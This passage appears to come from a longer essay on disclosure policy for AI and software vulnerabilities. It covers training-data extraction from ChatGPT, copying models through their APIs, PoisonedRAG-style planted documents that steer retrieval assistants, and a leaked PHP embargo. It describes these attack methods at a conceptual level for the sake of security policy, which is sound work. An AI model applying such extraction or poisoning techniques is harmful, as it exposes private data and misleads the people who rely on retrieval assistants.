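The same group then found that similar tricks could make code look harmless to a human reviewer but do something different when it ran. They called this attack Trojan Source. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of the Cambridge security researchers, the team warned four suppliers of language systems and nineteen suppliers of programming tools before publishing, which let them compare how two industries responded to nearly the same flaw.

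Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, reports that most toolmakers acted. After a 99-day embargo, GitHub and two other code-hosting sites, several code editors and the team behind the Rust programming language released defences. Oracle, which maintains Java, was among the exceptions and closed the report as "Not a Bug".

More than two years after the warning, vendors had fixed almost nothing in their language systems. Google appeared to have protected its translation service against lookalike and invisible characters, but not against characters that reverse text order. According to the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Microsoft was reportedly working on a fix too, but Boucher later credited only Google with one.

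Boucher suggests several reasons for the difference. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, and data scientists are less used to shipping urgent patches than people who build operating systems. Trojan Source also received more press coverage. The time and expense of retraining cannot be the whole explanation, because one defence the researchers had proposed, cleaning up the text before it reaches the model, requires no retraining.

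The comparison isn't entirely fair to the language companies, because a weaker reporting process may partly explain their weak response. For Trojan Source, the researchers negotiated a release date, obtained CVE identifiers and brought in CERT/CC. Boucher noticed that recipients paid more attention once a report had a CVE number. The researchers reported the language flaws more informally, by writing to people they knew of at the companies. They didn't try the bug bounties because they assumed such flaws would be out of scope.

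### Attacks that waited for a fix

Coordinated disclosure worked better when researchers extracted secrets from commercial language models. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than ten thousand passages of ChatGPT's training data for about $200. Their attack made the model stop behaving like a chat assistant and produce memorized text, some of which included real people's contact details. They gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing, as Carlini's rule about fixable systems required.

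The team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the timeline. Nasr noticed the model behaving strangely on 11 July 2023, while working on something else. On 31 July the researchers found that its output matched a public dataset, and on 30 August they sent OpenAI a draft of their paper. They published on 28 November. By then the published attack no longer worked on ChatGPT, at least when 404 Media tried to repeat it for *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*.

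But the researchers distinguish between patching an exploit, which is one way of attacking, and fixing the vulnerability. Although a filter can block the prompt they used, the model has still memorized its training data, and a completely different-looking prompt might extract it. OpenAI had time to stop the published attack, but 90 days is not long enough to work out why a model memorizes so much. A reader of the paper could therefore still look for another exploit.

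The embargo could not guarantee secrecy either. Nasr and colleagues mention that several other researchers found the same exploit in early August, weeks before OpenAI received the draft, although those researchers did not realize that the output was training data.

Carlini and others took more precautions in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which describes how to copy the final layer of a commercial model by sending it questions through its public interface. According to a blog post of the same title, they had the idea in 2020 but only realized in October 2023 that it would work on services like ChatGPT. They notified vulnerable services that December and published in March 2024. According to the paper, OpenAI gave permission before they extracted anything and helped them check the result, and they then deleted the data. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces,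 which made the attack impossible or more expensive. Here too, another group discovered the vulnerability independently at about the same time.

The companies could make these changes centrally for every customer. The translation services that Boucher's team had warned could do the same, so control over the service does not explain why the vendors responded so differently. A more likely reason is that model stealing costs the vendor money, while a manipulated translation mostly harms the person who relies on it. Schneier's point about externalities would lead us to expect this, as well as a slow response to poisoned documents, since the company using the assistant bears most of the damage. However, three cases are too few to settle the question.

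*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) is closer to the retrieval problem because it shows how to copy commercial embedding models, which retrievers use to match questions with passages. An attacker with a copy could design attacks on it that might also work on the original. The researchers told Cohere and OpenAI more than a month before publishing, and released their copied models and training code only to researchers who asked for access. The companies' customers still learned that copying was possible.

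### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

All of these attacks break a security goal, but many complaints about AI systems involve no such breach. A hiring model can rate one group of applicants unfairly without any attacker, for example. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a parallel process for such cases and defines a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour that falls outside the intent and scope of the model's design.

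The definition depends on the vendor stating the intent and scope. Under the proposal, vendors would do this in an extended model card, a document describing a system's purpose and known limits. For example, a vendor might state that its image generator is free of demographic bias, or that its chatbot has no protection against prompt injection. Outsiders could then report the generator as flawed if it showed bias, but could not report the chatbot for following an injected instruction.

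People expect models to make some mistakes, so Cattell and colleagues also have to separate flaws from ordinary errors. A reliable way to get any email past a spam filter deserves a report, but a single missed email doesn't. They therefore propose that a reporter submit sample inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the model card. The vendor would check the samples and could reject the report if, for instance, they are unrepresentative. If the vendor accepts the report, an automatic system would keep the samples and rerun them on later versions of the model, since retraining can bring an old flaw back.

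A reporter whose claim the vendor rejects could appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues say that in ordinary coordinated disclosure, the reporter's only option is to go public. The panel could examine confidential data that the vendor would not show a critic, and could recognize the flaw if the data did not refute it. Cattell and colleagues suggest that the outside experts whom policymakers want to audit AI systems could also serve on these panels. They expect most cases to end before an appeal, and planned a trial of the whole process at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference.

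This would help with the planted help-desk page. If the vendor promises in its model card that the assistant answers only from approved company documents, an answer taken from an attacker's page clearly breaks that promise. Without that promise, the vendor might deny that the assistant has a vulnerability, since the retriever and the model both worked as designed.

The proposal is weakened by letting vendors write the cards, because a vendor can limit what it is held responsible for by promising little. Cattell and colleagues themselves describe the card for one of Mistral's models as too sparse for the process. They would limit this problem with a "common use" clause, which brings a widespread use of a general-purpose model into scope even if the vendor never listed it, though someone would still have to decide how many users make a use common.

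### Do vendors use the delay to bury reports?

Google's decade without deadlines suggests that some vendors leave reported flaws unfixed when nobody sets a date. Reports can also be closed before anyone at the vendor has understood them. When Boucher's team reported Trojan Source through outside firms that sort incoming reports for vendors, those firms often quickly closed the reports as harmless. The researchers usually had to ask for a full-time employee of the vendor to review them.

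A deadline is a good way to handle vendors who don't reply. In academic work, *Evading and crashing anti-malware solutions via data collection overloading during analysis serialization* (2025) adopted a 90-day window modelled on Project Zero's. The researchers published after that time even if the maintainers had not replied or had disputed that the problem was a vulnerability. When a vendor refuses to issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the report at once and marks it "WontFix", reasoning that a bug with no security importance needs no secrecy. The team says that vendors now assess its reports more carefully as a result.

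Researchers sometimes give up on vendors too early. In January 2025 a researcher named Flesch published a way to make OpenAI's servers flood a website with connections, complaining that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had responded in time. CyberScoop reports that Flesch had found the flaw that same month and first posted the page about it on 10 January, so the companies had had at most ten days to respond. OpenAI disabled the faulty part of its service after the flaw was published, but given such short notice, this doesn't show that publication was necessary.

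Deadlines work only if the researcher is free to publish. Boucher notes that bug bounties typically restrict further disclosure while the vendor is working on a repair, so a researcher who wants the money may have to accept the vendor's timetable. Even when a deadline does lead to publication, the vendor may not fix the flaw. *Bad Characters* had been public since June 2021, yet most of the affected language services were still vulnerable two years later. This is also a problem for supporters of full publication, who expected publicity to make vendors act.

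### Who is left out of a private warning?

Researchers who disclose an attack privately notify only a short list, and large vendors are the easiest to include. Everyone else remains exposed during the embargo without knowing it. The developers of the programming language Julia were not on the list for Trojan Source. They changed the language to block the attack soon after Boucher's team published it, and could have done so months earlier if they had been notified.

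Warning a vendor doesn't always protect everyone who uses its model. After OpenAI blocked the data-extraction attack, a reporter for The Decoder tried it on a version of the same model in Microsoft's Azure cloud and still got a result (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*). Nasr and colleagues had also sent drafts to the makers of the open models they studied, but those makers could not fix copies that other people were already running.

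Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, even though a longer list of recipients is the obvious remedy. In its experience, wider sharing leads to more leaks and slower patches, and nobody applies consistent criteria for whom to include. Boucher's team similarly found two recipients of its embargoed report trying out the attack in public before the release date.

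A coordinator can manage disclosure to many vendors better than a researcher can. Boucher's team spent weeks of full-time work answering questions from the first 13 organisations. CERT/CC then gave them access to VINCE, its shared message board for researchers and vendors, and added more vendors, bringing the total to 19. The drawback is that companies typically pay no bounty for a flaw that reaches them through CERT/CC, which gives researchers a reason to approach the paying companies first and the others later.

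CERT/CC has less to report about coordinating flaws in AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a website launched in 2026 that forwards anyone's reports of AI flaws to developers, government agencies or CERT/CC. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported. People who do report a flaw often tell only one vendor and don't check whether other products share it. So far, CERT/CC's staff only plan to make that check and warn the other vendors. Even for ordinary software, CERT/CC's *Why This Guide* concludes from nearly three decades of coordination that many of the questions that arise have no single right answer.

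Companies that run retrieval assistants are especially likely to be left out of private disclosure. There are far too many of them for any notification list, and warning the language model's developer helps them only if the developer can fix the problem in the model. Announcements like Project Zero's early ones might reach them. A researcher could announce that an attack through planted documents exists and say when the details will be published. The companies could restrict who edits their files until then. Vendors would also find this warning harder to dismiss as theoretical than the vague ones Schneier remembers, because the proof would have a publication date.

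## The case for withholding attack details

Coordinated disclosure gives defenders time to repair a flaw before the attack is published. Supporters of withholding argue that this time doesn't help when nobody can make a repair, because the flaw will be as open after a 90-day deadline as it was before. Once the attack is published, attackers can use it the same day, while defenders get a warning and the hope of a later defence, which may never come.

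Publication is also permanent, while withheld details can still be published later, which favours caution when the risk is unclear. When the industry consortium MLCommons prepared its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, it treated every release decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. The argument for caution is weaker than it first appears, though, since a company that suffers an attack because nobody warned it can't undo the damage either.

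### Why the argument from software may not apply

Schneier and other supporters of full publication drew on experience with software. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain why publication works well there. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw entirely, and many programs install updates automatically. Software flaws are also easier to find than new scientific results, so attackers would probably have found many of them anyway. They accept that these facts make a reasonable case for publishing software vulnerabilities once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch, but they object to AI researchers applying the same conclusion to AI without checking whether the facts hold there.

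One of their examples is from 2003, when Matt Blaze, who had a background in computer security, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Blaze wrote that no simple countermeasure was completely effective except giving up master keys. Even where owners were willing to do that, someone had to change the locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths, who were used to more discretion, accused Blaze of irresponsibility.

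In another case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up and which no vendor can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to exploit social habits of this kind more often than ordinary software does. They tentatively conclude that publication will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases.

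They were writing about people misusing AI, not about attacks on AI systems, and the operator of a retrieval assistant can still change its software. But planted documents raise a similar difficulty, because they exploit the way the assistant normally works, which is to answer from what it retrieves.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI held back in February 2019. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". The company knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but thought the restriction would at first reduce how many could do so and allow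 time for debate.

The term fit poorly because the likely victims were people reading fake news, and no vendor could issue a fix to protect them. Critics still used the language of computer security. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that reproducing the model would take at least a couple of months and about $100,000. Howard welcomed the extra time and did not want zero-day releases to become normal in AI. But a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily find the money, while small groups that might have built defences could not. Howard did not know whether withholding the model was the better choice.

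Rowan Zellers was on the University of Washington team that built Grover, a model that wrote fake news and was also good at detecting it. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Zellers pointed out that security researchers routinely study the attacks an adversary might use, and argued that people defending against fake news needed the strongest available generator for the same reason.

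OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages while selected partners studied the larger versions. Before the last stage, two master's students at Brown University published their own version. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI released the full model after nine months, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The lack of strong evidence could mean that the staged release worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

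### Would publishing a poisoning attack help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe propose judging a publication by whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, whether defenders could find a solution, and whether that solution could spread. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is a useful test case because its details have been public for some time. It assumes an attacker who can add a few texts to the document store but can neither read the store nor query the language model. The attack usually succeeded, even in a store of about 2.7 million genuine texts and without access to the retriever. Zou and colleagues released their code.

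Even without a publication, attackers can discover knowledge themselves or learn it from one another, which Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". Planting text for an AI system to find is already a commercial service. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented research topic. The service put 13 posts on five public websites, and within an hour an AI search engine had cited one of the service's pages. Keeping the general technique secret would therefore protect hardly anyone.

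But an invented topic has no genuine pages to compete with, and Liu and colleagues do not claim they could reliably change any answer they chose. PoisonedRAG adds a method for writing texts that beat genuine pages on an established subject. Fewer attackers would work out that method for themselves, though how often attackers rediscover withheld methods is an empirical question.

Researchers sometimes also justify publishing an attack by saying that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse, because if every group relied on it, nobody would hold anything back. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

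Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Publication makes the most difference to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Releasing code extends the zone to people with very little skill. For example, an employee with a grudge may be able to edit the company's help pages but know nothing about embeddings. The employee can write a false page without help, but the retriever may rank the genuine page higher. PoisonedRAG's code would improve the false page's chances of being retrieved. It wouldn't help an outsider who can't add text to any source the assistant searches.

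A publication helps defenders more if they did not already know about the problem and if it leads more people to work on it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies employ many researchers and could discover a lot for themselves. The warning in PoisonedRAG therefore probably helped smaller firms most.

A warning about an attack is of limited use without a defence. Zou and colleagues tried several defences, including rewording the question and flagging texts with statistically unusual wording, and found them insufficient. Publication did encourage others to look for better ones. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which draws on earlier public work on poisoning, reports that hybrid retrieval, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, neutralised the paper's own gradient-based attacks. Those attacks use the retriever's internal calculations to optimise their wording. Hybrid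 retrieval is at best a partial answer, because PoisonedRAG has a version that needs no access to the retriever.

Finally, defenders have to put the solution in place. The operator of an AI search engine can change how it picks sources for all users at once. Companies that run their own assistants each have to change their own retriever, which is closer to the situation with Blaze's locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula for combining the answers. In this case the answers support publishing the general finding that a few planted texts can control an answer, because attackers already know the basic idea and smaller firms need the warning. The case for releasing the code is much weaker, because unskilled attackers gain the most from it and Zou and colleagues had no adequate defence to release with it. The framework also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress,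 so a researcher could have good reason to publish even if doing so slightly harms security.

### What each form of withholding costs

Publishing nothing has the greatest drawbacks, because nobody else can check the result, test a defence or learn to avoid the same mistake. Announcing only that an attack exists is a weak compromise, because it may already help attackers. Howard observes that showing a solution exists is often the hard part of a technical problem.

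Some researchers describe an attack in full but withhold the tools. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents a new poisoning attack, but the researchers say they will not publish an automated way to insert documents into live services, and they plan to warn the maintainers of affected open-source retrieval software before releasing a working attack. Because they have not finished giving those warnings, they do not claim to have completed responsible disclosure. Liu and colleagues published their measurements but not their templates for generating posts. By contrast, *POISONCRAFT* (2025), which presents another attack on retrieval systems, provides open code for "full transparency", so that developers can test their own models.

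Without code, other researchers have to rebuild the attack from the description. If their version fails, they can't tell whether the original result was wrong or they missed a detail. A company that tests its filters against a poor copy may wrongly conclude that they work.

Withholding code also protects people less than it used to, because AI systems can increasingly write the missing code. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and used a small, freely downloadable language model to choose its attacks. The worm used published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training ended. Those were ordinary software flaws, but an attacker with a similar tool would also need less help to turn a description of a poisoning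 attack into a program.

Redaction leaves the working examples out of an otherwise public paper. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), which concerns attacks on AI agents, redacts sensitive payloads in its public version. MLCommons goes further and discloses only the broad categories of jailbreak in its benchmark, not the specific attacks. A second reason for its secrecy is that developers could train their models to pass a published test. Redaction prevents readers from judging whether the examples were realistic, and defenders learn what kind of attack to expect but have no working example to test.

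Giving vetted people access on request reduces these drawbacks. Guan and colleagues are working with their university on a way for qualified researchers to obtain the worm's code, and they plan to release the test environment to everyone. MLCommons reserves its full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Zellers's team shared the largest Grover model with more than 30 research teams, but Zellers found checking every applicant slow and disliked that the team had made up the rules on its own. Vetting also favours people with recognised credentials, such as university researchers, who can easily explain why they want a poisoning tool. A small company's IT department may not know that such a tool exists.

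Delayed release limits research the least in the long run, since anyone can eventually repeat the work. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) withholds exploit instructions, patches and the names of private targets while disclosure is pending, and concedes that outsiders can't fully rerun its experiments until then. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues publicly released the largest Grover model after several months, by which time other groups had released large models of their own. But a delay protects people only if defenses improve in the meantime, for example through a better detector or a patch. When no fix is in sight, researchers can only guess at a suitable release date.

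### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

After GPT-2, OpenAI took part in a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups. The partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations for three groups. Researchers should report more about their work, including its likely consequences and the computing power used, and should discuss those consequences routinely. Reporting computing power is partly a security measure, because it indicates what an attacker would need to repeat the work. Research leaders should review risks early and commend people who point them out. Conferences and journals should check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, and should set up a separate review for papers that pose a significant risk.

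The Partnership on AI thinks a separate review could be particularly important for papers that demonstrate attacks, because researchers need to warn people without giving malicious users an easy method. Reviewers from several disciplines could ask the authors to redact parts of a paper, release it in stages or restrict the code to vetted people. The Partnership does not want reviewers to rely only on the authors' own list of risks, since authors would then have a reason to leave out the serious ones.

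The Partnership on AI would reserve redaction and staged release for rare cases in which the risks outweigh the benefits of openness. It also admits that outsiders have trouble telling whether a company is withholding something for safety or to protect its technology. Similarly, some researchers dismissed OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as a publicity stunt.

Security conferences now have rules of this general kind. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, list six that set ethics requirements for 2026 and reserve the right to reject papers that do not comply. USENIX Security, for example, requires authors to state their mitigations or list the risks they left unmitigated. None of the requirements in Happe and Cito's comparison obliges authors to withhold code.

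### How withholding differs from security through obscurity

A researcher who withholds an exploit can still tell everyone who is able to act, rather than relying on attackers' ignorance. Liu and colleagues recommended defences and reported their findings to all ten AI search services they had studied. Guan and colleagues told several Canadian government bodies about their worm. But a vendor that learns of a flaw and tells nobody denies its customers the chance to protect themselves.

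Zou and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle to justify testing PoisonedRAG with an attacker who has full access to the retriever. By the same principle, designers should assume that attackers already have any exploit a researcher has withheld. A researcher can agree with this and still withhold the exploit, because publishing it could give it to attackers sooner.

Whether withholding attack details amounts to relying on obscurity depends on what people do with the warning. If Liu and colleagues warn an AI search service and it changes nothing because their templates are private, it is relying on obscurity, and the researchers' discretion has made that easier. Telling every affected party is also hard. *ToxicRAG* plans to notify maintainers, but they are only some of the people at risk.

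### Does withholding create false confidence?

Critics of withholding reply that it makes people feel safer than they are. In The Gradient, Zellers warned that locking down research prototypes might amplify threats instead of preventing them. Zellers also doubted that letting outsiders try a model without seeing its weights would solve the problem, because it would probably either fail to stop malicious use or hinder people building defences.

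Experience with Grover partly supports the critics. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that Grover's detector could identify many of the articles Grover had written, but when the team used the detector to filter them, the articles that got through were harder to detect. The detector could learn to identify these too by training on many of them, which defenders need a generator to produce. But an attacker with the detector can filter articles in the same way, so Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. OpenAI released a detector with the full GPT-2 and admitted that it would help adversaries evade detection.

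Withholding can also give researchers false confidence. Happe and Cito examined 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. In 57% of the papers the authors recognised the risk of misuse, but only 15% reported a concrete mitigation, and Happe and Cito counted restricting access to the code as one. Researchers can therefore withhold their code, believe they have dealt with the risk and give defenders no advice. Only 31% of the papers included advice for defenders, and most of it was generic.

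This is a good objection to withholding the details and doing nothing else. Liu and colleagues avoided part of the problem by publishing how well their planted posts worked, including that eight of ten AI search services cited an invented concept within a week. A company that reads those results has little reason to feel safe, although it still has to find its own way to test its assistant.

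## Does secrecy stop attackers from finding and using an attack?

Withholding an attack protects people only while attackers cannot discover it themselves or cannot use it once they have. Security researchers used to argue about this mostly from experience. In October 2026 they gained a mathematical model of the problem and an unplanned test, when news of two serious flaws in the programming language PHP spread before the patch was released.

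### Why closed systems attract bad hackers

Critics of obscurity have long complained that it lets attackers learn of a problem before most defenders do. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) try to prove this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose.

In their game, each hacker picks one system to examine, or none. Good hackers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, and bad hackers exploit it or sell it. An open system costs nothing to examine. A closed one costs $k$, because its owner hides how it works or might sue people who look. The first hacker to find a usable flaw in a system wins it. When $n$ hackers examine the same system, hacker $i$ wins with probability

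$$p_i = \frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(s_j)}$$

where $s_i$ is the hacker's skill and $w$ converts skill into a weight, with more skill always giving more weight. A hacker with weight 3 beats a single rival with weight 1 three times out of four. A hacker with no rivals always wins.

In this game, good and bad hackers are equally skilled and differ only in what they stand to gain. A criminal buyer may pay a large sum for a serious flaw, while reporting it brings a modest bounty at best, some reputation and the satisfaction of having helped. All hackers prefer fewer rivals, so the closed system is attractive because fewer people examine it. But only hackers who expect a large reward will accept $k$ to avoid rivals, and those hackers are more often bad. Economists call this kind of effect adverse selection.

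Suppose there are two equally skilled hackers, one open system and one closed system, and each hacker has a 20% chance of being bad. Winning is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 3 to a good one, and examining the closed system reduces a hacker's payoff by 2.

A good hacker never chooses the closed system. At best, the move would raise the chance of winning from a half to a certainty, which is worth 1.5 to a good hacker and costs 2. A bad hacker therefore knows that a good rival will be at the open system. If bad hackers choose the closed system, each of them can expect the following:

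| Bad hacker's choice | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Open system | 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |
| Closed system | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9 | 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7 |

So bad hackers choose the closed system. A bad hacker wins it whenever at least one of the two hackers is bad, which happens 36% of the time. In the open system, a good hacker wins 96% of the time and a bad hacker never wins.

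The example separates the two groups completely because the hackers have equal skill and the good hacker's reward is small. Park and Park let skill vary and prove a weaker result for two hackers. If a bad hacker's reward is at least $2k$, a flaw found in the closed system is more likely to have been found by a bad hacker than a flaw found in the open one. A higher cost may keep bad hackers away too, in which case secrecy works.

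In the example, nobody examines the closed system 64% of the time, which is what supporters of secrecy hope for. Park and Park's answer is a larger game with many hackers. With enough of them, somebody almost certainly finds a flaw in both systems, and the closed system is then more likely to fall to a bad hacker overall. (This also requires that very large rewards be more common among bad hackers than good ones.)

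Park and Park calculate how many hackers are enough when 20% are bad. If bad hackers value a win twice as much as good ones on average and skill makes little difference, six to nine are enough, depending on the cost of entry. Their upper bound rises to 4,303 if the two groups are almost equally motivated, skill matters a lot, and the cost of entry is high. They consider these bounds very conservative. PHP surely attracts enough hackers under most of these settings, but one company's internal assistant might not attract six.

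The proof also requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. If everyone has to pay even a little, the result may fail when the number of hackers becomes very large, though Park and Park still expect it to hold for realistic numbers.

### What if nobody fixes the reported flaw?

Park and Park's game leaves out what happens after the discovery. They count a good hacker's win as a success for security because they assume that the report leads to a fix. Of their assumptions, this one is the most likely to fail for planted documents.

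In the two-hacker example, let $f$ be the share of reported flaws that owners fix in time, and suppose attackers learn of the rest and exploit them. Attackers then break the open system with probability $0.96(1-f)$ and the closed one with probability 0.36. The open system is safer only if owners fix more than 62.5% of reported flaws. If they fix half, attackers break the open system with probability 0.48.

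Openness compares better when many hackers are looking for flaws, because someone will find one in either system. Suppose good hackers find the flaw before attackers do 80% of the time in the open system and 60% of the time in the closed one. If owners fix 90% of the flaws good hackers report, attackers break the open system 28% of the time and the closed one 46% of the time. If owners fix only 10%, the open system is only slightly safer, with attackers breaking it 92% of the time and the closed one 94% of the time.

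Park and Park expect AI to strengthen their result. Good hackers may lose interest as unfixed reports pile up, and bad hackers may gain more as AI makes flaws easier to exploit, so the closed system would attract an even worse mix of hackers. That is plausible, but the unfixed reports also lower $f$, which makes it less useful for a good hacker to win.

The game also compares hidden and open designs, not withheld and published attacks. The selection argument still partly applies, because it supports Lent and colleagues' view that attackers have more reason than busy defenders to reconstruct a withheld method. But publishing the method saves both groups that work, so the benefit of publishing again depends on what defenders can do with the information.

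### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Nobody can directly measure how often attackers find a flaw during an embargo, because they don't announce their discoveries. In its 2025 policy FAQ, Google Project Zero said it could not know for sure when an attacker had already found a bug it reported, but that this happened regularly enough to influence its policy. Researchers can more easily count how often honest finders report the same bug, but that count leaves out anyone who finds the bug and doesn't report it.

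Reports from 2026 suggest that such collisions have become much more common. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. A staff member who handled the reports told him that once somebody uses an AI tool to find a flaw, nearly identical reports follow within days.

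Linux developers fared worse that spring. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux, so that they could prepare patches for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, other people independently found and published the same class of flaw, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

People chose to write about these cases because they are striking, so they don't show how often this happens. Anthropic has a broader view because its models find many flaws in other people's software. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to turn up in another model's search. This indicates the direction of the change but not its size.

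The time from a patch to a working attack has also shrunk. A 2017 study cited in TechSpot's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero* put the median time from vulnerability to working exploit at 22 days. In 2026 Anand took 30 minutes, with a language model's help, to build an exploit from the changes in a security patch for React, a popular web framework. The comparison is rough because one skilled person's best time is not a median, but The Decoder notes that experienced engineers used to need days for the same job.

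Attackers may not need a finished patch. Willison (2026) relays an account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion, his website was receiving requests that tested for the flaw. These requests don't show that anyone broke in, but their speed suggests that automated programs were watching the public code.

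If an AI system can work out the rest of an attack from a hint, limited disclosure gives away much of what the researcher meant to keep secret. The risk is greatest when the hint points to particular code. A patch to a named file narrows an attacker's search much more than a general warning that planted documents can mislead retrieval assistants does.

### The PHP embargo

About 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP. The PHP Foundation, which has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, had known of the underlying problem since 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), the maintainers were not concerned at first, then debated how to fix the problem without breaking other people's extensions. In Park and Park's terms, good hackers had won an open system, but finding the problem did not promptly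 lead to a fix.

At the foundation's request, the security firm Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that on 11 August a Calif researcher found a way to exploit the flaw, and researchers at OpenAI found it later the same day. The two groups were working together, so their discoveries are weak evidence about rediscovery. The security firm Wiz worked independently, so its findings are better evidence. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* reports that Wiz found both of the flaws that PHP eventually patched, although Tom's Hardware credits it with only one.

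Fixing the flaw required major changes to PHP's engine and took about two months. By the end, researchers, maintainers, security companies and government agencies all knew about it.

On 20 October, the day before the patch, somebody posted on the forum Hacker News that two critical PHP flaws were about to become public. The post gave their CVE identifiers and the affected versions, and said attackers could use the flaws to take over servers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. It cited unnamed sources, so one of the many people under the embargo may have leaked the information. Within hours, a researcher posted what were supposedly the full details with two proofs of concept, though iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) could not confirm that the proofs of concept worked.

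Some attackers may not have needed the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the post. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that Amazon's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) detected attempts four days before disclosure. The attackers might have found the flaws themselves or heard about them through an earlier, less public leak.

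OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes the following days in more detail, using data from the security firm's honeypots. The first request that looked like an attempt to exploit one of the flaws arrived about 16 hours before the patch. A second type of attack appeared within a few hours of the patch. One attacker sent 269 requests with a tool that included its own name in them. The honeypots could record such attempts but could not show whether they would have worked.

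Many organisations took websites offline as a precaution. They included London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and the Australian Signals Directorate, whose site carried the official advice on the flaws.

Very few confirmed break-ins followed. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that one Dutch laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 exploitation requests from over 600 addresses by 26 October. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded attackers taking control of a honeypot 35 times, but had deliberately made it easy to attack. Three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed intrusions, mostly through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet.

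That count is probably too low. One version of the attack reads passwords out of a server's memory without leaving a malicious program behind, so an operator who patched late cannot prove that nobody stole anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes an intrusion at an organisation with ties to the US government. The attacker entered through a firewall, then tried passwords against every user account.

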